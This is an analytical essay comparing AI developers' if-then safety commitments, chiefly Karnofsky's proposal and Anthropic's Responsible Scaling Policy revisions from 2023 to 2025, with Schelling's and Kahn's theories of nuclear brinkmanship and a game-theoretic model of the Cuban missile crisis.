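# If-Then AI Safety Commitments Compared with Brinkmanship

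## If-then commitments, brinkmanship and how to compare them

An if-then commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that, if a model turns out to have a stated dangerous capability, the developer will delay or halt until stated safeguards are in place. Since late 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have published such promises. Brinkmanship is an older idea from Cold War nuclear strategy. A state that practises it exposes itself and a rival to a rising risk of shared disaster, hoping that the rival gives way first. The two are worth comparing because both involve moving in steps towards something very bad, and because AI developers, like the nuclear powers, watch each other as they do so.

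### One commitment, taken apart

Holden Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though he credits the term to another paper. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs, gives a detailed example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it. A model that could coach any determined user through the work would remove the limit set by scarce expertise.

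The "if" part names a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model has crossed it when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as one point of reference.

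Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold is difficult. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a biological weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel, see where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, closer to quizzes in chemistry and biology. A model that fails such a quiz would probably also fail to help a novice build a weapon, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Careless prompting can also hide a model's abilities, and memorised answers can make it seem more capable than it is. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, in which the developer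 acts when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

The "then" part requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, since anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A red team tests the protections against misuse by trying to break them, and approves them only if its attacks fail.

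Finally, a developer that cannot provide the safeguards should delay releasing or even storing the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. A single commitment can therefore require pausing both release and development, and a company may find one pause far easier to bear than the other.

A trigger is the event or finding that puts the "then" part into force, and it is automatic when nobody has to make a fresh decision. Karnofsky's example is not automatic, because somebody has to judge whether a set of imperfect tests adds up to a "substantial chance" and whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer could remove much of that judgment by writing a test score and a red-team result into the promise, but it would then be bound by the test even if it was a bad one. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards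 to particular levels of capability, while Google DeepMind left itself free to choose safeguards case by case. If the safeguards were late, Google DeepMind allowed itself either a halt or "additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

Competitors play only a small part in if-then commitments, mainly as a reason why a commitment might fail. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete on the quality of their safeguards. He also suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a developer from its promise if someone who had made no such promise came close to building more capable models. He does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and wants regulation to back them.

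### Threats of mutual ruin

The purpose of brinkmanship is to influence a rival. The theory comes largely from the American economist Thomas Schelling and starts by distinguishing a commitment from a threat. A commitment fixes what I will do, while a threat, according to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), fixes "a course of reaction", a rule for responding to whatever the other side does.

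He uses a small game to show why this matters. Column moves first and can choose I or II. If Column chooses I, Row's best reply gives Column 2 and Row 1. Row would rather have Column choose II, which gives Column only 1, so Row threatens to answer I with a different reply that leaves both with 0. If Column believes the threat, it chooses II, since 1 is better than 0, and Row gets the outcome it wanted without having to act. But both players know that if Column chooses I anyway, Row would rather take its 1 than carry out the threat.

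A threat to do something that would also hurt the threatener is hard to believe, and it gets harder to believe as the harm grows. In Schelling's example, a man threatens to blow up himself and a companion unless the companion closes the window, and the companion leaves it open. One remedy is for the threatener to give up the choice in advance. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion, defining the limits objectively, and attaching the threat to acts that everyone can see. For instance, it may make sense to punish carrying weapons rather than using them. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" because a Soviet attack would have involved the United States whether or not its leaders still wanted a war. Karnofsky uses the same metaphor, but in his version the developer's own model trips the wire.

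When no such arrangement is available, or it is too frightening to set up, Schelling's other remedy is "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener says that disaster may follow, and that even the threatener cannot be sure whether it will. Saying only that it "may" follow would be useless if the threatener still had a choice. The uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control, such as an accident, a false alarm or a third party.

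Schelling's everyday example is two people in a rowing boat. The threat "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water" is not believable, but a threat to keep rocking the boat until the other person rows can be, provided that the rocking really might tip it over. His example for superpowers is a black box with a roulette wheel inside, which spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner sets it going and cannot stop it until the other side complies. Schelling treats a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week of refusal as roughly equivalent to a steady weekly loss worth 1 per cent of that disaster. The cumulative risk is a little under 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. A government might still bring itself to start, because no single week looks suicidal.

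A small risk also leaves room for mistakes. Suppose a state threatens certain war but has misread its rival, which cannot or will not stop. The state must then fight or lose its credibility. If it had threatened only a one-in-twenty chance of war, it could carry out the threat and would probably still avoid war.

Schelling defines brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that its creator does not completely control. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, rather than the usual cliff edge where someone can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Nobody on the slope knows quite how slippery it is, so two climbers tied together there can frighten each other.

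Brinkmanship depends on an element of chance, which Schelling finds partly in the way governments decide. In a crisis, the outcome may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready, and what a subordinate with delegated authority does. He argues that such risks exist but doesn't estimate their size, and the theory works only if they are large enough to scare people. A contributor to a policy roundtable at RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning about how dangerous such abstractions can be. If leaders keep control of events at every step, brinkmanship creates little risk of accidental war, and the rival has little reason to give in.

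A threat also needs a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. Schelling observes in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken addition "And if you stop I won't." Without that promise, the person threatened has no reason to stop, and a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a reason to strike first.

The promise is easier to believe when the threatener wants to deter a rival, meaning to keep it from starting something. The threatener sets up the trip wire and waits, and the rival sees each day that staying back is safe. Compelling a rival to act, or to stop something already under way, is harder. The threatener usually has to start the danger itself and keep it going until the rival complies, as with the black box. It has to set a deadline that is long enough for the rival to obey and short enough to matter. It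 also has to be able to stop or reverse the pressure afterwards, because otherwise, as Schelling notes, compliance brings no relief. Even then, the rival may worry that giving in once will lead to a second demand.

### Kahn's ladder

The best-known image of this climb is the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. It begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. It has forty-four rungs, divided by six thresholds, and ends in "spasm war", when a nation launches its entire arsenal, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). Nuclear weapons are first used at rung fifteen, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using them after that. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the ladder a convenient list of options and insists that no path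 from crisis to all-out war is inevitable. He also thought that one aggressive party can start a quarrel but that de-escalation usually takes both sides. Kahn puts more emphasis than Schelling on deliberate choice. In *On Escalation* (1965), nations make decisions at every rung, and he thinks they are more likely to choose annihilation than to reach it by accident. Risk is still central to his account, as it is to Schelling's, because *The Concept of Escalation* (1970) identifies the main restraint as the fear that the other side will react, or overreact, much more than the drawbacks of the next step itself.

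Kahn also thought that some rungs matter more than others. He argued that once a war had started, no other line was as clear or as easy to understand as the one between using and not using nuclear weapons. Some strategists wanted to build policy around that "firebreak". Bernard Brodie objected in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, that a response should depend on what the enemy seems to intend and should not follow automatically because the enemy has crossed some barrier. An AI developer faces a very similar choice between a fixed trigger and case-by-case judgment. The developer has the further difficulty that a capability threshold may rest on tests that only the developer has run, whereas both sides in a war can see a nuclear explosion.

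### Three games

Many accounts of escalation, including a modern summary of Kahn in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, compare it to the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but would rather yield than have neither side yield. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each pair.

| | B yields | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
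| **A goes on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A does better to yield if it is sure that B will go on (2 against 1), and to go on if it is sure that B will yield (4 against 3). Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so each tries to look like the one who will not yield. Neither would deliberately choose the bottom right corner, where both go on, but brinkmanship works by making it possible for them to end up there anyway.

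Two other games can look much the same from outside, since in all three a rival may simply keep going.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, though both would gain if both stopped. In the table, this means swapping the 1s and the 2s, so that yielding alone becomes a player's worst outcome. A player who dislikes where things are heading will still continue unless the shared disaster becomes bad enough, or likely enough, to turn the game into chicken.

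In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if it is sure that the other will stop too. Swapping the payoffs of 3 and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma makes stopping together the best outcome for both. Schelling describes a similar situation in which a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, yet each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. He finds the same logic among business partners who each suspect the others of planning to run off with the money. More threats would not help the householder or the burglar, who need some way to be sure of each other.

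### The five conditions

Taken together, this gives five conditions for calling something brinkmanship. A real case may meet some of them and miss others.

1. **There is a rival whose conduct someone is trying to change.** A developer that would halt at the same threshold if it had no competitors does not meet this condition.
2. **The disaster would strike both sides.** Lost sales that hurt only the company that pauses are a cost, and perhaps a large one, but they are not a shared disaster.
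3. **The risk rises by steps and is partly out of anyone's control.** Steps alone are not enough. If one person can safely switch the danger on and off, the boat is not rocking.
4. **Neither side knows how much risk the other will bear.** If both knew, the side with less stomach for it could give way at the start, and there would be nothing to find out by climbing.
5. **The danger falls quickly once someone backs down.** This is Schelling's assurance, and it has to be true as well as believed. If a third party keeps the danger high, giving way buys very little.

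## The Cuban missile crisis as a model of brinkmanship

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of brinkmanship. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) retells the crisis and then models it as a game with rough numbers. Working through the game shows how a rising risk can make one side give way, and how much the outcome depends on where the risk comes from.

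### Thirteen days

In the late summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began to install about forty nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some could reach Washington, and others could reach most large American cities. The Soviet Union had very few missiles at home that could reach these targets, and American reconnaissance had found only four. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected the United States to accept the missiles in Cuba once they were in place, and planned to use them to force a settlement over Berlin. On 14 and 15 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites. President John F. Kennedy saw the pictures on 16 October and called together a group of advisers, the ExComm.

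For the first two days the ExComm seriously discussed only attacks: an air strike on the missile sites, a wider strike that included the airfields, or an invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had also raised the idea of a naval blockade, which would not remove any missiles but was unlikely to start a war at once. The military chiefs wanted a massive air strike and said they would rather do nothing than bomb the missile sites alone. This put several civilians off bombing altogether and unintentionally improved the blockade's chances. The blockade won a straw vote by 11 to 6 on 20 October, and Kennedy announced it on television two days later.

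Both governments de-escalated as well as escalated. Soviet ships carrying the longer-range missiles stopped or turned round. The US Navy let a tanker through and released a freighter, the Marucla, after boarding and briefly inspecting it. Khrushchev seems to have taken American restraint as a sign that he could get more. On 26 October he privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well.

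Neither side knew how far the other would go. The Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, that the crisis must not lead to war. By the 25th it was willing to withdraw, but wanted to seek better terms first. The Americans did not know this. ExComm members thought that hard-liners had forced Khrushchev to send the second letter, or even that he was no longer in charge, but the top Soviet governing body had approved both letters. The most dangerous days therefore came after the Soviets had already decided that they could withdraw.

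On Saturday 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Moscow had not intended this; a local commander had read his orders more broadly than his superiors meant. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had told his gunners to fire on American planes and refused a Soviet request to withdraw the order. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. According to political scientists Pauly and McDermott, the fighters that took off to intercept it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because that was standard procedure during an alert. At another point in the crisis, the American general Curtis LeMay, without telling the president, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points to where Soviet radar would see them.

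The closest call may have come at sea, where American forces were pursuing a Soviet submarine, B-59, whose batteries had run down. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, describe extreme heat and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines near the blockade line. The Americans did not know that B-59 also carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Accounts differ on what happened next.

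- Vadim Orlov, a member of the crew, recalled in an account translated by the National Security Archive that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, first raged that they would die but sink the Americans too. He then mastered his anger, consulted two other officers and surfaced.
- In a version that became public at a conference in Havana in 2002, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.
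- Dixit and colleagues also retell a newer account by the historian Serhii Plokhy, in which the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. American planes dropped flares, and Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered a dive and the torpedo made ready. Arkhipov was still outside because a signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. He saw an American ship signal an apology, and Savitsky cancelled the order.
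- Arkhipov himself played down both his own part and how near Savitsky came to firing. In an account that the National Security Archive reproduces, he said that a plane's searchlights had blinded the men on the bridge. The captain might have dived by instinct, and after that nobody would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it.

The accounts all show that a few exhausted men, out of contact with both leaders, could have started a nuclear exchange, though they differ on almost everything else.

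By that Saturday the ExComm was planning an air strike for Monday, or Tuesday at the latest. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said, "We haven't got but one more day." That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, gave the Soviet ambassador an offer. If the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and bombers, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove its missiles from Turkey a few months later, provided that Moscow never publicly mentioned their removal. Kennedy wanted an answer within 12 to 24 hours. On Sunday morning Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to dismantle the missiles, a decision he seems to have made before the offer reached him.

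This case clearly meets three of the five conditions for brinkmanship. Each government was trying to change what the other did, a nuclear war would have struck both, and neither knew how much risk the other would accept. It is less clear that the danger fell quickly once Khrushchev backed down. The American military chiefs still wanted their air strike, and if Khrushchev had expected men like LeMay to attack anyway, he would have had little reason to give in. The two governments did not settle the details until 20 November. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on 31 October the US Navy forced another Soviet submarine to the surface, and that the Navy still did not know it carried a nuclear-tipped torpedo. Scholars dispute whether the case meets the remaining condition, that the risk was partly out of anyone's control.

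### The game

The usual game of chicken has one move. Dixit and colleagues extend it to thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October. On each day, both sides choose whether to concede or hold out. If only one concedes, it loses L and the other gains W. If both concede, both get 0. If neither does, disaster strikes with probability p, and each side suffers its own loss from catastrophe, C. Otherwise, they play again the next day with a higher p. On the last day p is 1, so the game has to end.

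Both sides know W and L, but each knows only its own C. Its rival knows only that C is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, Cmax. A side whose C is below L will never concede, because it minds losing more than the disaster. A side whose C is close to Cmax will give up early. Each day, a side concedes if its C is above that day's threshold. The threshold falls as the risk grows, so only the tougher sides, those with a lower C, are left in the later stages.

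It is easiest to start on the last day. Call that day's threshold t and the previous day's threshold s. Anyone with a C above s has already conceded, so the rival's C lies somewhere between 0 and s. The rival concedes today if its C is between t and s, which has probability q = (s − t)/s. A player who is deciding what to do can then compare two expected payoffs:

- **Concede:** −(1 − q)L. The player loses L unless the rival also concedes.
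- **Hold out:** qW − (1 − q)C. The player wins if the rival concedes and suffers the disaster if it does not.

A player exactly at the threshold finds the two equally good, which gives C = L + Wq/(1 − q). Since that player's C is t, and q/(1 − q) equals (s − t)/t, the condition becomes

t = L + W(s − t)/t.

If W and L are both 1, this reduces to s = t². A threshold of 1.2 on the last day therefore implies a threshold of 1.44 the day before. A remaining player concedes with probability 0.24/1.44, or one in six. Both hold out, and disaster follows, with probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, or about 69 per cent.

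About 69 per cent of the players still in the game have a C below 1 and would hold out whatever they expected from their rival. Another 14 per cent have a C between 1 and 1.2. They would rather lose than suffer the disaster, but they hold out too, gambling on the one-in-six chance that the other side will give way first. If two players from this second group meet, the disaster happens even though both would have preferred to back down.

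Earlier days work in much the same way, except that a player who holds out may get another chance to concede. A player at today's threshold is choosing between conceding now and conceding tomorrow. Waiting may bring a win if the rival gives in today, and may avoid the loss if both concede tomorrow, but it also means running today's risk of disaster. With W and L equal to 1, the equations of Dixit and colleagues simplify to

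s = pt² + (1 − p)u,

where u is tomorrow's threshold. (If this gives a value below t, nobody concedes that day and s equals t.) When p is 1 the rule for the last day returns. To solve the whole game, they guess the final threshold, work back to the first day, and adjust the guess until the starting value equals Cmax.

### Numbers for October 1962

Dixit and colleagues set W and L at 1 and Cmax at 10, so one player in ten would never concede. They start p at 1 per cent on 16 October, raise it to 20 per cent by the time the blockade takes effect, and increase it steeply over the last three days. They emphasise that all these values are guesses, though informed by the history of the crisis. The daily results below come from an earlier version of the paper, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019). The last column gives each day's risk if the crisis lasts until then.

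| October | p (input) | Threshold | Chance that each side concedes | Risk of disaster that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 22.7% | 29.9% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 21.4% | 46.4% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 16.0% | 70.6% |

Although the danger is greatest in the last two days, the chance of a concession falls over that period because the players who are easy to frighten have already conceded. A rival who has tolerated a great deal of risk will probably tolerate more.

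Dixit and colleagues highlight a risk of nearly 50 per cent on the last Saturday and nearly 60 per cent over the whole crisis. The Saturday figure follows from the inputs, but the total seems to be an arithmetic mistake. The crisis reaches a given day only if neither side has conceded and no disaster has struck before then. With a threshold of 4.33 on 22 October, the chance that neither side is soft enough to concede by that evening is 0.433 × 0.433, or about 19 per cent. Most games therefore end early and peacefully. Multiplying the daily figures through gives a total risk of about 16 per cent.

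That is the risk at the start, before anyone knows how stubborn the two sides are. The real crisis lasted until 28 October. If both sides hold out that long, the inputs imply a 96 per cent chance of disaster by the end of the 27th, so either the world was extremely lucky or the inputs are too high.

There is good reason to doubt the model's inputs. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began, and later between one in three and even. He was most likely talking about the crisis as a whole, but the model uses figures of this size for single days. It sets the risk of nuclear war at 100 per cent on the last day partly because the game needs an ending. Dixit and colleagues argue that American invasion plans would otherwise have gone ahead, but an invasion would not have made nuclear war certain. They tried values of Cmax from 5 to 20, varied the other parameters too,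 and found broadly similar results. This is some reassurance about Cmax, but less about the daily risks, which nobody knows how to measure.

During the crisis, junior staff thought the risk of war was much lower than senior officials did. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They reasoned that Khrushchev would have to back down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Ellsberg later decided that the senior officials' estimates had been right, because junior staff had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

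The model is more useful for explaining the course of the crisis. Khrushchev had seen Kennedy at a summit in Vienna and during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, both in 1961, and probably thought him weak, which in the model means a high C. That would explain why Khrushchev started a crisis he went on to lose. The length of the crisis suggests that both sides were very tough. Even if the Soviet decision of 22 October counts as the concession, it implies a C of about 4.3, well below the average of 5. But the evidence would also fit if both sides were less tough and underestimated the risk until the last two days, and the model gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

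The game also leaves out how the crisis ended. In the game one side wins and the other loses, unless both happen to give up on the same day. Khrushchev backed down in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the missiles from Turkey. Such a trade was possible throughout the second week, and may have made waiting more attractive than it is in the game. Zagare (2014), in *A game-theoretic history of the Cuban missile crisis*, reviewed earlier game-theoretic explanations of the crisis and found all of them incomplete or deficient. He judged Schelling's explanation inconsistent with what most historians think happened.

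### Advice for people on the brink

Dixit and colleagues finish with five lessons for anyone who practises brinkmanship:

1. Start small and safe.
2. Raise the risks gradually.
3. Keep revising your estimate of how much the rival will bear.
4. Keep enough control to hold the risk high enough to make the rival comply, but low enough for you to tolerate.
5. Watch for signs that the situation is getting out of hand, and be ready to take back control and de-escalate.

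Kennedy's choice of a blockade is a good example of starting small, but both sides badly underestimated each other's toughness and corrected themselves almost too late. Khrushchev realized almost too late that events were getting out of control, and Dixit and colleagues are not sure that the American leaders ever fully realized it. The advice about keeping control comes from this history. It could not come from the game, because a player there can do nothing about the risk except concede.

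Going gradually also has a cost, since it takes time. Kennedy's speech set no deadline, which left Khrushchev free to stall. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned on 25 October that "A plateau here is the most dangerous thing." Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, gives this worry a mathematical form for conventional wars between nuclear powers. At every moment such a war may end by conventional means or turn nuclear by accident, so a longer war carries more risk. Evenly matched armies fight for longer. If the defender wins with probability w, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

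n / (n + a/(w(1 − w))),

where n is the rate of nuclear accidents and a sets how fast wars end conventionally. Suppose, purely for illustration, that n and a are equal. The chance of a nuclear exchange is then 20 per cent for an even contest and about 8 per cent if one side is nine times as likely to win as the other. Schram suggests that this is one reason why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly and with such force. A government that follows the same reasoning in a crisis might skip several rungs of the ladder to get it over with. Schram leaves open whether a larger first blow or a more hurried decision would bring dangers of its own, and in October 1962 the quick option was an air strike on missiles that the CIA thought were partly operational.

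### Chance or choice

Schelling brought in chance because no sane leader would choose a nuclear war. Pauly and McDermott object that a person still has to choose it, unless someone has built a machine that retaliates automatically. Even if a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, there is no nuclear war until the other side retaliates. Pauly and McDermott would replace Schelling's slippery slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, perhaps hurt, and can still decide whether to go further down or climb back up.

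Much of what happened in October 1962 fits this picture. The United States did not attack in response to the loss of its U-2. Khrushchev sent a protest when LeMay's bombers appeared on Soviet radar, and Savitsky surfaced his submarine. The model's 100 per cent risk on the last day comes from an American invasion, which Kennedy would have had to order. In a roundtable on the article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*), Jacques Hymans recalls a similar argument about 1914. Trachtenberg held that the German chancellor gave up trying to keep the peace and let events run, rather than losing control of them.

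The political scientist Robert Powell had earlier concluded that such threats are empty if leaders are rational, since they will keep limited actions limited. Pauly and McDermott don't go that far, because they doubt that leaders are so dependable. An angry or frightened president may do something that a calm one would not, and may not know beforehand what that will be. He may also act on a false alarm, and the early-warning radars that the United States hastily turned south during the crisis were prone to them. Sometimes the decision belongs to someone else, such as a commander with authority to fire. Pauly and McDermott therefore think that accidents alone contribute less to the danger than Schelling supposed, but that crises are even more unstable than his theory implies, because much of the chance comes from the people making the decisions.

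How much of Schelling's argument this overturns depends on who is making the choice. Savitsky's decision was his own choice, but for Kennedy and Khrushchev it was as much a matter of luck as a fault in a warning system would have been. Dixit and colleagues take a similar view of the crisis, describing each "side" as a loose coalition of people with different aims and information, not all of whom the leaders could direct. A leader can make a credible threat out of what his subordinates might do, even if every one of them acts deliberately. It is harder for him to make one out of his own next decision, unless his rival thinks he might lose self-control.

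Earlier orders also create the conditions in which leaders make decisions. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), a University of Chicago article, identifies military units' move from peacetime routine to crisis deployment as one of the dynamics that pushed both leaders towards the brink. McNamara told the Navy to run a softer blockade than usual, but it mostly followed its standard procedures. Each additional day at sea produced more encounters in which someone might make a bad decision. Schram's point about time therefore applies to human error as well as equipment failure.

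This dispute somewhat weakens the model. Although p can include human decisions, the model treats it as fixed in advance. Kennedy could lower the risk without conceding, and he did so by letting a ship pass and putting off an air strike, so a rival who knows this has less to fear from each extra day of the crisis.

Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, questions whether such threats work. Leaders tend to think their rivals more united and competent than they are, so they may mistake an accident for a deliberate act. A government that threatens only an accident may also seem afraid to make a clearer threat. Nuclear powers have had crises for eight decades without a nuclear war, and Rovner suspects that these threats neither win concessions nor do much to cause escalation. In their reply, Pauly and McDermott grant that the net effect is unclear and, discussing the war in Ukraine,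 add that luck may have mattered more than anyone likes to admit. The missile crisis offers one exception to the tendency Rovner describes, because the ExComm saw a divided Soviet leadership behind two letters that the same Soviet body had approved.

The timing of Khrushchev's retreat partly supports both sides. He and his colleagues were willing to withdraw by 25 October, two days before the U-2 was shot down and B-59 surfaced, so those incidents cannot explain their willingness. But they spent those two days seeking better terms, and stopped the morning after the incidents. Fear of war seems to have persuaded them to withdraw, and seeing that they were losing control of events may have persuaded them to do it quickly.

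## Anthropic's safety levels and automatic pause, 2023 to 2025

Kennedy and Khrushchev worked out their steps during the crisis, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set its own in advance in a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect on 19 September 2023. It was the first AI company to publish such a framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven others that have since done so.

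### The ladder of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures protected the model, mainly against theft, and Anthropic needed them before it could train or store a model at that level. Deployment measures governed how customers and Anthropic's own staff used the model.

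| Level | What the model can do | Containment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful (Claude 2) | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usual good practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
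| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to replicate by itself | Security that should stop most non-state thieves and make theft expensive even for states; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Automatic detection of misuse; long attacks by expert red teams that fail to get dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised to define this level before training an ASL-3 model | | |

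To determine which safety level applied, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". This is roughly the amount of computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. If a company doubles its computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from results, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

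A model might jump past a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic set a buffer of six times effective compute. If danger begins at 600 units, for example, the alarm should go off at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger it, but the next test would come after a fourfold increase at the latest, at 396 units, which leaves some room to continue training while the testers work. If Anthropic skipped that test, the next would come at 1,584 units, well past 600.

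The policy also set out what Anthropic would do when a test raised the alarm:

- If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and go on training.
- If they were not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
- If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and then resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
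- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

A test result was enough to pause training automatically, but the company used its own judgment about whether the test had been too cautious and training could resume. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

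Anthropic's safety levels describe its own models, whereas Kahn's rungs are mostly things that one side does to another. Anthropic was not trying to make a rival give way, so the policy does not meet the first of the five conditions for brinkmanship. It has more in common with Schelling's slippery slope, because nobody could be sure how capable the next training run would make a model. But Anthropic designed the tests and the buffer to remove as much of that uncertainty as possible, while brinkmanship depends on it.

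### October 2024: from fixed tests to an argued case

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, changed much of this system thirteen months later. Under the first version, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication would have counted as ASL-3. The new version turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", reached when a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen called for ASL-3. It gave no evidence for this in the policy. The new version also added a threshold for a model that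 could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic also dropped fixed tests. It would now have to argue, from all the evidence it had, that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one.

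This was stricter than the old rule in one respect, because doubt alone could now trigger stronger safeguards, but it also left much more to judgment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the case and the safeguards were good enough. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted that it is hard to specify exact safeguards in advance, but objected that vaguer standards make the procedure very important, and that this procedure amounted to little more than those two people deciding. A more ambitious procedure, it argued, would have included strong outside auditing.

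Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, on the grounds that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. Still, the buffer was substantial. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and at that rate a sixfold buffer is about six months of progress.

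The duty to pause also became narrower. If ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic could first use quicker or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare. It would still pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. But late deployment safeguards would no longer delay training.

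### Two changes in the spring of 2025

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before training models at the level below. It said that keeping the promise would add needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups. Instead, it would review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split the AI research threshold in two.

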